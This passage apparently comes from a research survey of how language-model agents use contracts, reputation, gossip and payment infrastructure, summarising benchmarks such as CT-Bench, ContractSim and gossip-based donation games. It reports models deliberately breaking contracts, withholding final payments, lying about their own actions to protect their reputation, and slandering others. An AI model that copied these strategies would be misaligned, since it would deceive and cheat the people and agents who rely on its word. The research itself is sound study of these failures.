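In the third form, a points contract, the players agree how many of their 20 finishing points each will give the other on reaching the goal, and the program transfers the points at the end. The contract can't mention squares. Instead of the deal above, the players might each promise 10 points. They would still depend on non-binding promises for the chips, but a player who blocked its partner would miss out on the partner's 10 points. On a mutually dependent board, helping the partner takes two chips, worth 10 points, so the transfer would only just make up for them.

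Like Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, points contracts let the agent choose its action. The other two forms remove that choice for every square they cover.

### Which form worked?

The results below are averages across the six models. The inequality measure is 0 when both players score the same and 0.5 when one gets everything. "Broken promises" are refusals to honour the non-binding promises that players make alongside a contract. Players can't break the contracts themselves.

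| Contract | Joint reward, share of maximum | Inequality | Both players finished | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.18 | 60% | 32% |
| Points | 78% | 0.17 | 62% | 30% |
| Squares, in natural language | 75% | 0.21 | 57% | 33% |
| Squares, compiled | 89% | 0.12 | 79% | 29% |

Only the compiled contracts clearly raised the joint reward. Players made 38% fewer promises under these contracts, which already covered some of the squares they needed.

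The improvement came from three of the six models:

| Model | Broken promises without a contract | Joint reward without a contract | Points | Natural language | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 52% | 53% | 60% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 66% | 69% | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 73% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 84% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
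| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 97% | 99% | 77% | 96% |

Qwen3-30B still broke 86% of its promises under points contracts, although these should have discouraged players from doing so. A player gives up 5 points to honour a promise, and a partner who finishes can owe that player up to 20. Some of these contracts promised one player nothing, so that player had no new reason to help. But the small overall change suggests that these models mostly failed to act on the incentive, and that taking the decision away from them worked better.

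The natural-language contracts did the most harm on mutually dependent boards. Both players finished in 46% of those games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a compiled one. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 of the 2 squares each player needed, so the players still had to make further promises. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with compiled contracts, but proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7 with natural-language ones. When models refused to trade, they cited the contract 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% of the time under compiled ones. The models seem to have treated an incomplete contract as complete.

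Misinterpretation by the judge is a less likely explanation. The judge made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. The researchers checked only approvals, so they could have missed moves that the judge wrongly rejected. But in a second version of the game, players made almost the same number of moves under contract with either form, which suggests that wrongful rejections were rare.

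The comparison doesn't show that code itself made the difference, because compiled contracts also gave the players a short list of terms to check and confirm before they started. A plain-English summary might have helped just as much, but CT-Bench doesn't include that condition.

In the second version, players swap chips on the spot, so they don't have to trust each other to hand them over later. They earned 81% of the maximum without a contract, 84% with a compiled one and 73% with a natural-language one. The large benefit of compiled contracts in the main version therefore seems to come mostly from securing help that would otherwise depend on a promise.

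### Who gained from the contracts?

On asymmetric boards, compiled contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. The scoring helps explain why. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points, while Blue needs one red chip to finish. If each player supplies a chip for one of the other's steps, Blue's score rises from 0 to 70, but Red still uses six chips and scores 70. Red gains only if Blue supplies more chips than Red does. For example, if Blue supplies two and Red supplies one, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65.

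To get that deal, Red would have to find an equally short route across two blue squares and ask Blue to pay for both. The models rarely managed this. About half of the compiled contracts on asymmetric boards gave both players the same number of squares. Both players beat their solo scores on only 6% of these boards. The even split was a poor result for a principal represented by Red, because Red got nothing when it could have asked for more.

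Points contracts were often very unequal. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player would receive anything under the contract. In one negotiation between copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for all 20 of Blue's finishing points in exchange for one red chip. Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then proposed 15 but said it would accept 18 if Red refused, so Red refused. Under the 18-point contract, if both take the shortest route, Red scores 83 and Blue 57, compared with 70 and 0 without a deal. The contract is less fair than an even swap of squares, but it gives both players a reason to sign.

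Red also got about 60% of the points when both players were in the same position, perhaps because it always spoke first. The proposer has a similar advantage in Christoffersen and colleagues' theory, although in this game the other player could make counter-offers. On asymmetric boards, GPT-4.1 playing as Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both sides could see each other's position, but only 5.1 when neither could.

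### A supplier contract that nothing enforces

In CT-Bench, a program or a judge carries out every contract. Sajja and Zimmermann instead test whether models keep contracts voluntarily. In their benchmark, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in natural language and then perform it over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even-numbered weeks. They can't renegotiate or exchange messages after signing, and nobody gives refunds.

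The customer has $200 and needs at least one of each dish in every production week. The caterer starts with $20 or $40. In the most uncertain environments, ingredient prices vary, up to half of an ingredient order can fail to arrive, and up to two units of each stored ingredient can spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer sees the prices, shortages and spoilage. The customer sees which dishes arrive but can't tell whether a missing pizza is due to bad luck, poor planning or a decision not to cook it.

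To judge the models' behaviour, Sajja and Zimmermann compute three reference strategies:

- The rational complier earns as much as it can while satisfying the contract with at least 95% probability, assuming that the other side complies.
- The rational exploiter responds to a complier in whatever way pays best. In this game, an exploiting caterer takes the money and delivers nothing, and an exploiting customer never pays.
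- The rational conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops performing.

They value each contract by what the two parties could expect if both were conditional compliers. This separates the quality of the agreement from whether the models would keep it.

### Drafting under uncertainty

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of six environments. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. With no randomness, their contracts were fairly efficient, and some couldn't have been improved for one side without making the other worse off.

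Uncertainty made the contracts much worse. In the environment that combined high uncertainty with low dish values and little starting cash, only 3 of the 9 pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the other highly uncertain environment 7 of the 9 did, and in each of the remaining four environments all 9 did. Across all environments, 15% of the signed contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal, even if both sides complied.

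A simple bargaining program found contracts in the hardest environment that benefited both sides. It starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches, using only rough estimates of what each offer is worth. The comparison with the models somewhat favours the program, because its results are the best contracts from many runs, while each model pairing's result is an average of three. Still, the program's results show that negotiators could find such contracts without sharing their private information.

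The models usually left out contingency clauses, even though these would have allowed better contracts in uncertain environments. When Sajja and Zimmermann prompted them to consider such clauses, the models added them, but the contracts were hardly any easier to keep. A clause helps only if it covers what is likely to go wrong, and the models apparently couldn't predict that well enough. Telling them to accept only contracts that would leave them better off had no significant effect either, which suggests that they misjudged what the contracts were worth.

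The models also sometimes passed over an earlier offer that was better for them than the final contract. Depending on the model, they did so in 14 to 32% of negotiations as suppliers and in 0 to 28% as customers.

### Do the models keep their contracts?

For the second stage, Sajja and Zimmermann used 180 contracts of their own rather than those the models had negotiated. They prompted the models to maximise their own profit or utility and didn't tell them to honour the contract. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first when its partner was a conditional complier. The gain compares the model's earnings with what a conditional complier would have earned in its place.

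| Model | Broke the contract as customer | Gain | Broke the contract as supplier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $3 | 42% | $5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $12 | 16% | −$8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $22 | 29% | $6 |

A single missed payment or delivery counts as a breach, so in these figures a model can mostly keep a contract and still be counted as breaking it. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the terms in 83% of the weeks before its partner broke them, which is equivalent to missing one payment in six. It typically withheld the last payment, after receiving all the food.

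As the chance that a compliant supplier could keep the contract rose from 55% to 95%, the breach rate stayed roughly the same, which suggests that difficulty was not the main cause of breaches. A preliminary analysis, in which Claude Opus 5.5 classified the models' reasoning, labelled 94% of the customers' breaches deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'. The suppliers' other breaches came from misreading the terms or planning badly, for example by running out of ingredients.

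One of the 180 contracts shows why a supplier might break a contract on purpose. The caterer has to deliver two of each dish in every production week, for a total price of $180. The payments are $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the second payment, the caterer has received $130 and delivered food priced at $36. The last four payments total only $50, but the ingredients for the remaining four deliveries would cost about $96 at average prices, even if every order arrived in full. A caterer that cares only about profit would stop there. Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way in one game and stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

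This incentive arises from how Sajja and Zimmermann drafted the contracts. They searched for terms that would bring the most total benefit if both sides complied, but did not require the terms to discourage breaches. Later payments would give the caterer more reason to continue, but would also let the customer withhold more at the end. Without enforcement, whoever acts last has a reason to default, and the payment schedule partly determines how much they gain by it.

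### When is it rational to comply?

As with cooperation in a repeated game, a selfish party has a reason to honour its contracts if it will keep dealing with the same partner. Sajja and Zimmermann show that this incentive works when both sides see every breach and give future contracts enough weight. With the running example's payoffs, that weight must again be at least 1/2.

They also give an argument that applies to a single contract. If the other side can tell in advance that a party plans to exploit the contract, it won't sign, so an agent that can hold itself to a plan does better by planning to comply. But this doesn't rule out small breaches near the end. In the catering contract above, a customer who plans to withhold the last $6 is still worth contracting with if the caterer would profit without that money. By the time the customer defaults, the caterer has nothing left to withhold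 in return. GPT-5.6 Sol's missing final payments are breaches of this kind.

Breach rates fell considerably, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when Sajja and Zimmermann told the models to avoid being the first to violate the contract, or told them that they were in a repeated game and might lose future business. The models in fact played each game only once. Earnings also fell. With both instructions, customers earned about as much as the conditional complier, while suppliers earned substantially less.

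A principal that gains from breaches therefore has a reason to leave these instructions out. The claim that the game is repeated would also stop working if the agent could find out it was false.

The models were better at protecting themselves. When the other side never performed, they usually stopped performing too, though not always quickly. As a caterer whose customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing, while Gemini lost $11 on average and Claude lost $20. A caterer that kept trying to comply would have lost $28.

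### Does automatic enforcement solve the problem?

The two benchmarks used different tasks, and CT-Bench tested mostly older models, so their results can't be compared directly. Together, they suggest that enforcement fixes breaches but makes drafting mistakes more harmful.

A program enforces only what the contract contains. In CT-Bench, the compiled contracts covered about two thirds of the squares that players needed on mutually dependent boards, and the rest still depended on promises. A program also enforces terms that the parties can't meet. ContractSim's negotiated contracts had a 90% chance of succeeding on average if both sides did their best. If CT-Bench's rule that a party who can't pay scores 0 applied to these contracts, one in ten would leave a party who had tried to comply with a score of 0.

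Enforcement can also hold a party to a bad deal. Without it, a party harmed by one of ContractSim's contracts could stop carrying it out. These dangers rarely arise in CT-Bench, because chips are plentiful and both sides can usually see each other's position.

Better contingency clauses would help, but a program can apply them only to events it can observe. A clause that excused the caterer whenever ingredients spoiled would require evidence of spoilage, but only the caterer sees that evidence, so a dishonest caterer could claim spoilage every week. The clauses that ContractSim can evaluate avoid this problem because they depend on deliveries and payments, which both sides see. For example, the customer may deduct the price of missing dishes from the next payment, whatever the reason. This rule is easy to enforce, but the caterer loses money even when the dishes are missing because of bad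 luck.

Turning a contract into code still requires interpreting it. In CT-Bench's compiled form, the judge model interprets the agreement once, before the game begins, and either player can reject its summary. In the natural-language form, the judge interprets the agreement during play, when a mistake immediately makes a player lose a chip and nobody can object. This makes early interpretation safer, but it requires the parties to foresee what they will need.

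The interpreters did well on contracts that left little to interpret. CT-Bench's judge had to match moves to a list of squares. In ContractSim, Gemini 3.6 Flash translated the contracts for scoring, and a manual check of the 159 final agreements found no errors, but the prompts had required negotiators to state every price, quantity and payment explicitly. Neither benchmark tests whether a model could fairly judge a vague duty, such as using fresh ingredients where possible, or a contract that negotiators worded to mislead the judge.

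Contracts may not be worthwhile with every partner. In CT-Bench's mixed games on mutually dependent boards, Qwen3-30B kept only 6 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 moved first, it averaged 0 points without a contract and 54 with a compiled one. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises, and it and GPT-4.1 together scored 130 to 134 points without a contract but only 120 with one. With 20 boards per pairing, chance may account for some of that drop, but the contracts clearly didn't help this pair. GPT-4.1 would have needed to know how its partner had treated others to tell whether it could do without a contract.

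## Can language models build and use reputations?

A contract is useful once both sides have read it, but a reputation depends on more than two agents. A witness has to report truthfully what an agent did. Later partners have to understand the report, judge whether the conduct deserves cooperation, and act on that judgement. The agent also has to expect all of this when it chooses how to act, or it has no selfish reason to behave well.

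In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes gave agents central access to information about one another's past actions, so the agents did not have to report it themselves. They found that cooperation could emerge over generations in donation games with a fixed end, where selfish players should never cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues object that this result depended on favourable starting conditions and covered few models. They therefore tested whether selfish agents could build reputations themselves by gossiping.

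### A game in which nobody can repay a favour

In each round of Zhu and colleagues' donation game, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. Agents alternated between the two roles, and no pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. The game had nine agents and lasted 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so each agent made four decisions as a donor.

Only the recipient sees what the donor did. In the version with gossip, the recipient then writes a public message of up to 150 words in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read before acting. The prompt describes the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contains no instruction to cooperate.

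Zhu and colleagues first work out what such agents should do. They should always defect if they know when the game ends, even if everyone sees every action, or if nobody else learns what they did. Cooperation becomes possible when the game is endless and others find out. Suppose donors help only recipients who have never defected. With cost c, benefit b and discount factor γ, a donor that always cooperates can expect

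−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that defects gets 0 now and 0 afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ c/b, the usual threshold for public records. In this game, c/b is 1/5.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can support cooperation at the same threshold if recipients report honestly. But recipients in their proof have no positive reason to be honest, because a report affects how others treat the donor and not the recipient's own payoff. They also lose nothing by lying, so a small bribe would be enough to change the report.

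The strategy in the proof also has the weakness of image scoring, because a donor who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad record too. The log holds enough information to excuse such refusals, but the agents have to agree to excuse them. Universal defection remains an equilibrium.

### Does gossip make models cooperate?

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs per condition. The table shows how often donors cooperated.

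| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

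Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models. When the game had a known end, six of them stopped cooperating, roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost regardless of the conditions.

The "endless" games also stopped after 36 rounds, although the prompt said they would continue. They could not have continued under the stated rules, because nine agents run out of new partners after 36 rounds. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents believing the prompt, and an agent that counted the possible pairs could have worked out that the game had to end.

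The prompt also set the discount factor, and some models changed their behavior in response. At a factor of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek with reasoning never cooperated and o4-mini cooperated 1% of the time. At 0.5, they cooperated 80% and 97% of the time. In one explanation, DeepSeek put the value of cooperating at about 2, which matches the formula above. GPT-4o mini always cooperated at both levels.

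Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models aren't inherently less cooperative and respond better to incentives. In the donation game with gossip, the four models they class as reasoning models cooperated 85% of the time on average, about as often as the four chat models, at 87%. The reasoning models differed mainly in defecting more consistently when cooperation didn't pay. Reasoning helped more in a second game, a Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners in which both players choose at once and then gossip about each other. There, DeepSeek cooperated 100% of the time with reasoning and 68% without. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time, compared with 94% as a donor in the donation game.

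Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which low-quality goods were cheaper to make but buyers could post public reviews. When DeepSeek with reasoning ran the agents, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, and buyers chose expensive customised products 95% of the time, up from 8%. With GPT-4o mini, the share of high-quality goods rose only from 0% to 13%, and buyers stopped buying customised products. Gossip can evidently support trade as well as donations, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model.

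### How much does the prompt supply?

Donors learned from the prompt that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them and that this might affect how others treated them later. The prompt therefore supplied part of the expectation that makes a reputation valuable. In the main experiments, it also included instructions for checking whether a single departure from a strategy would be beneficial.

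Zhu and colleagues removed this explanation in one set of runs and concluded that it wasn't critical. That holds for their strongest models, since DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated 100% of the time in both games and o4-mini at least 93%. But Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell from 70% to 14% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 94% to 58% in the donation game. Gemini's rose from 60% to 91% in the donation game.

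Removing the notes that agents write to themselves after each round had equally uneven effects. In the donation game, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely, while Gemini's cooperation rate rose to 98%. A cooperation rate measured under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how one of these weaker models would behave under another.

### Choosing partners by reputation

Agents in the donation game have to take whichever partner they get. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet in which agents can also choose their partners. (MASs are multi-agent systems, and a different group developed the LR2 method.)

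After each encounter, a RepuNet agent writes an assessment of its partner, for example that the partner puts its own interests before the community's, and adds a score from −1 to 1. It also updates its assessment of itself. If the encounter pleased or annoyed it, it can gossip to other agents, who then revise their own assessments. Each agent then decides whether to keep its link to the other for future encounters.

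In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues used 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, giving some prosocial preferences and others selfish ones. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which the partner could break a promise about dividing the returns. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged across five runs.

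| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no verdicts | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Nearly all the benefit remained when agents could judge only partners they had met themselves, so much of it may come from direct reciprocity and from dropping bad partners. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off agents with low reputations, which protects cooperators even if no agent changes its behaviour. The agents with prosocial preferences also gave the others someone to cooperate with from the start, much as the fixed discriminators did for Anastassacos and colleagues' learners. Ren and colleagues show that a reputation system can keep a group that includes prosocial agents cooperating, but it is harder to get strangers who are all selfish to cooperate.

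Knowing which model was used is also not enough to predict how often agents cooperate without either mechanism. GPT-4o mini cooperated 9% of the time in this Prisoner's Dilemma but 91% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' version without gossip, which used different payoffs, prompts and matching rules. Ren and colleagues ran further tests with three other models, but their main results come from GPT-4o mini alone.

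### Histories, scores or written verdicts?

CoopEval gave agents raw histories, and reputation scored lowest of all the mechanisms it tested. Rates were much higher with gossip in Zhu and colleagues' study, but their game also makes cooperation easier, so the difference doesn't prove that written verdicts work better. In their game, the recipient gains five times what the cooperator gives up, compared with twice in CoopEval. Their agents also discount the next round by only 1%, while CoopEval's face a 20% chance that there won't be one.

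Zhu and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they replaced the messages in the donation game with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one condition the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and in the other they all knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning.

| Model | Digits, no agreed meaning | Digits, agreed meaning | Written gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
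| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 36% | 69% |
| Mean | 43% | 77% | 86% |

Agreeing on the digits raised average cooperation by 34 percentage points, and replacing them with written messages added only 9 more. Four models did worse with digits than with messages, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that digits can't fully replace language. With only five runs per condition, though, each of those four gaps is within or close to its margin of error. Five of the eight models cooperated at least 80% of the time with only an agreed digit.

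The examples from o4-mini suggest why the agreement matters so much. Without it, a donor defected because the signals had no established meaning and so couldn't bring it any reward. The recipient then sent a 0 to mark the defection, as the convention would have required. The model already read the digits in the natural way, but as a donor it couldn't count on others to do the same. Words have more of this shared meaning, because models learn it in training. The learner that Lin and colleagues trained started without shared meanings and had to discover what a rating meant from its effect on later rewards.

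Agents that agree on what the digits mean may still lack a shared rule for assigning them. Knowing that 1 means approval doesn't tell a recipient whether a donor who refused a known defector deserves a 1 or a 0. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues report a test in which agents receive an assessment rule such as stern judging, so the benefit of such a rule for language models remains an inference from the theory and from the simpler convention about what the digits mean.

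Researchers can at least find out which rule a model already uses. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes prompting a model about interactions in many contexts and turning its answers into an assessment rule of the kind used in theories of indirect reciprocity. Simulations then test whether people could sustain cooperation if that rule decided their reputations. The method is about human cooperation, but it could also show in advance whether two models would judge the same refusal differently.

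Such disagreements were unlikely in Zhu and colleagues' main tests, because every agent in a group ran on the same model and read the same log. In a market with several companies' models, one model might label refusing a defector as fair while another labels it selfish. Each RepuNet agent keeps its own verdicts, so two agents can disagree about the same partner, but Ren and colleagues' cooperation rates don't isolate the effect of those disagreements.

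### When more history reduces cooperation

A longer record should help an agent tell an accident from a habit, but it often has the opposite effect. *The Memory Curse* tested seven open models in four games that lasted up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Partners stayed the same, so the study concerns direct reciprocity, but the agents faced the same task of judging a partner from a record. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are the rates in the public goods game:

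| Model | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 10 | Last 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

Two rounds of history helped every model, but most then did worse as the history grew longer. The effect depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma however long the history was, but it almost never cooperated in this game when given the longest history.

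The content of the history affected cooperation more than its length did, so long prompts confusing the models cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers showed agents in the Trust game 80 rounds of history but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, even though the record was as long as before. A single defection can provoke retaliation, and both then stay in the history for many rounds.

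The researchers also paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points with Llama 4 Scout in the Trust game. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation further, perhaps because it gave the model more room to list old defections. With 80 rounds of history in the Trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first.

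Training can reduce the effect. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the Trust game, which it wasn't trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the researchers paired the model with copies of itself in these tests. It may have learned to cooperate with anyone, while a reputation system needs agents that refuse to cooperate with defectors.

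A simpler remedy is to show agents less history. Zhu and colleagues have their agents read the entire public log, which would become impractical in a large population, and they suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. This shortens the prompt but keeps all of that partner's old defections. A system could also drop old entries, which needn't weaken deterrence much, since even a brief exclusion can deter defection.

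### False praise and slander

The models responded to invented histories of cooperation much as they would have to real ones, so anyone who can falsify the record can obtain cooperation for an agent whose conduct doesn't justify it.

Zhu and colleagues' agents made false reports without being instructed to. Gemini thanked a donor that had defected for cooperating, and Qwen3 accused a donor that had cooperated of defecting and urged others not to help it. These reports may be errors rather than strategy, since neither reporting agent had anything obvious to gain. Either way, they matter to the donor, because each agent is a recipient only four times and each donation is worth 5.

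Models may also be reluctant to criticise. In Ren and colleagues' energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which they contrast with human gossip. But participation was around 85% by the end, so there was mostly good news to report. A measure of sentiment also can't show whether the praise was accurate. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models mostly described them in neutral terms, though a neutral message can still warn others if it states the facts.

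Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Zhu and colleagues first added a greedy agent that always defected and never wrote messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Its silence made it easier to resist. Only the recipient witnesses a refusal, so if the greedy agent had written messages, it could have accused the agents that refused to help it of selfishness.

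Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. They explain that capable agents compared the public reports with their own experience. For instance, an agent that reads a false accusation against itself knows the accuser is lying. The test doesn't show how many attackers it would take to outweigh the honest reports.

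Cooperation was much more fragile when both donors and recipients could report what the donors had done. The last column shows how often donors reported truthfully.

| Model | Cooperation, recipients report | Cooperation, donors report too | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
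| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, and cooperation collapsed in three of the eight groups, although Zhu and colleagues stress that most models still cooperated. Llama 4 Maverick's honesty rate equals its cooperation rate, which would happen if the model always claimed to have cooperated.

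In explaining one such lie, Qwen3 predicted that the recipient would contradict it but that later donors would be unsure which report to believe, so it defected and claimed to have cooperated. This was a poor strategy for the group, since Qwen3's agents earned nothing, while DeepSeek's reasoning agents, which never lied, earned the maximum. But Qwen3 was right about later donors, because a donor who sees only two conflicting messages can't tell which is true.

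## What must exist outside the agents for payments, contracts and records to hold?

A later donor could tell which of two conflicting reports was true if somebody else had recorded the donation. In most of the experiments so far, the program running the game could keep this record. It has access to every action, collects every fine and gives each agent one name for the whole game. Outside a simulation, somebody has to build and run systems that do these jobs, and they will make mistakes.

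Payments, contracts and records depend on shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents deal with one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls these systems agent infrastructure. It compares training an agent to behave well with training drivers, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras.

### How good does detection have to be?

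The running contract fines a defector 1.5, and defecting gains 1. If the enforcer detects a defection with probability p, the expected fine is 1.5p, which exceeds the gain only when p is above 2/3. For a fine f and a gain g, the condition is

p > g/f.

A larger fine can make up for poor detection. The fine has to be above 2 points if the enforcer catches half of all defections, and above 10 if it catches a tenth. But a defector earns at most 3 points from a round, so it may not be able to pay a fine that large unless it put down a deposit first. Raising a fine beyond what an agent can pay adds no further deterrence.

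False alarms weaken the contract too. Suppose the enforcer fines cooperators by mistake with probability r. Cooperating then lowers the expected fine by only (p − r)f, so the condition becomes p − r > g/f. With a fine of 1.5, detecting 70% of defections is enough if the enforcer never fines cooperators. But with 5% false alarms, cooperating lowers the expected fine by only 1.5 × 0.65 = 0.975, which is less than the gain from defecting.

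### Who could enforce a contract?

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents, does this on Base. Base is a blockchain, a shared public ledger on which programs called smart contracts can hold money and pay it out. A job goes through four steps:

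1. The client opens a job that names the provider, a budget, an expiry date and, if it wants one, an evaluator.
2. The client's payment goes into a smart contract that holds the money for every job on the system.
3. The provider does the work, and the evaluator may check it.
4. If the job succeeds, the smart contract pays the provider, minus fees. If it fails or expires, the client gets a refund.

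The models that broke their contracts in ContractSim had no restraint like this. Under escrow, a buyer can't withhold the last payment, because it has already handed over the money. Whether the seller has reason to do honest work depends on how reliably the evaluator detects fakes. Suppose a job pays 10 and costs the seller 6. Honest work earns 4, while faking it earns 10 if the evaluator doesn't notice. Honest work therefore earns more on average only if the evaluator catches more than 60% of fakes.

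Automatic settlement pays the seller directly. In x402, a web payment protocol, an agent requests something such as data, and the server replies with its payment terms. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A service called a facilitator then checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey blockchain payments between agents and warn that such a transfer proves only that the buyer paid. The seller can still deliver the wrong thing, or nothing. They describe a design called A402, which uses cryptography to make the payment final only when the seller releases a secret that depends on having run the service. This could work for a computation, but not for a pizza, because delivering one produces no such secret. Chan and colleagues see the same limit on smart contracts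 in general, which can't enforce an agreement about, for example, a building's appearance without a reliable digital source of information about it.

An arbitrator can look at evidence that a program can't read. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree to reverse a payment between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Banks already void fraudulent transactions. But sellers find it hard to plan if their sales can be reversed, and users who expect a refund have less reason to supervise their agents. The arbitrator may also have little evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blockchain shows that a transfer took place, but not why an agent made it or what happened outside the ledger.

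Finally, a court could hold the principal responsible. Agents are not legal entities, so Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. The link could serve as evidence that an agent made a contract on a particular principal's behalf. An intermediary could keep the principal's name private and reveal it only when somebody has a claim. Chan and colleagues leave open when the law should enforce commitments between agents.

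Liability allows much larger penalties than a deposit does, because it can draw on money that the agent itself doesn't hold. But legal action is slow and expensive. Among the agents on Base whose direct payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total. Hardly anyone would sue over that, so for small deals the chance of a penalty is close to zero however clear the law is. Escrow and automatic settlement suit small deals better, and the courts suit larger ones.

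### How much must a new name cost?

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent can't discard it. Suppose players in the running example trust newcomers. An agent can defect, earn 3, buy a new name for k points and repeat. It needs the new name only if another round follows, which happens with probability δ, so it nets an average of 3 − δk per round. An honest agent earns 2, so the price must be at least 1/δ to deter serial defection. At CoopEval's continuation probability of 0.8, that is 1.25 points.

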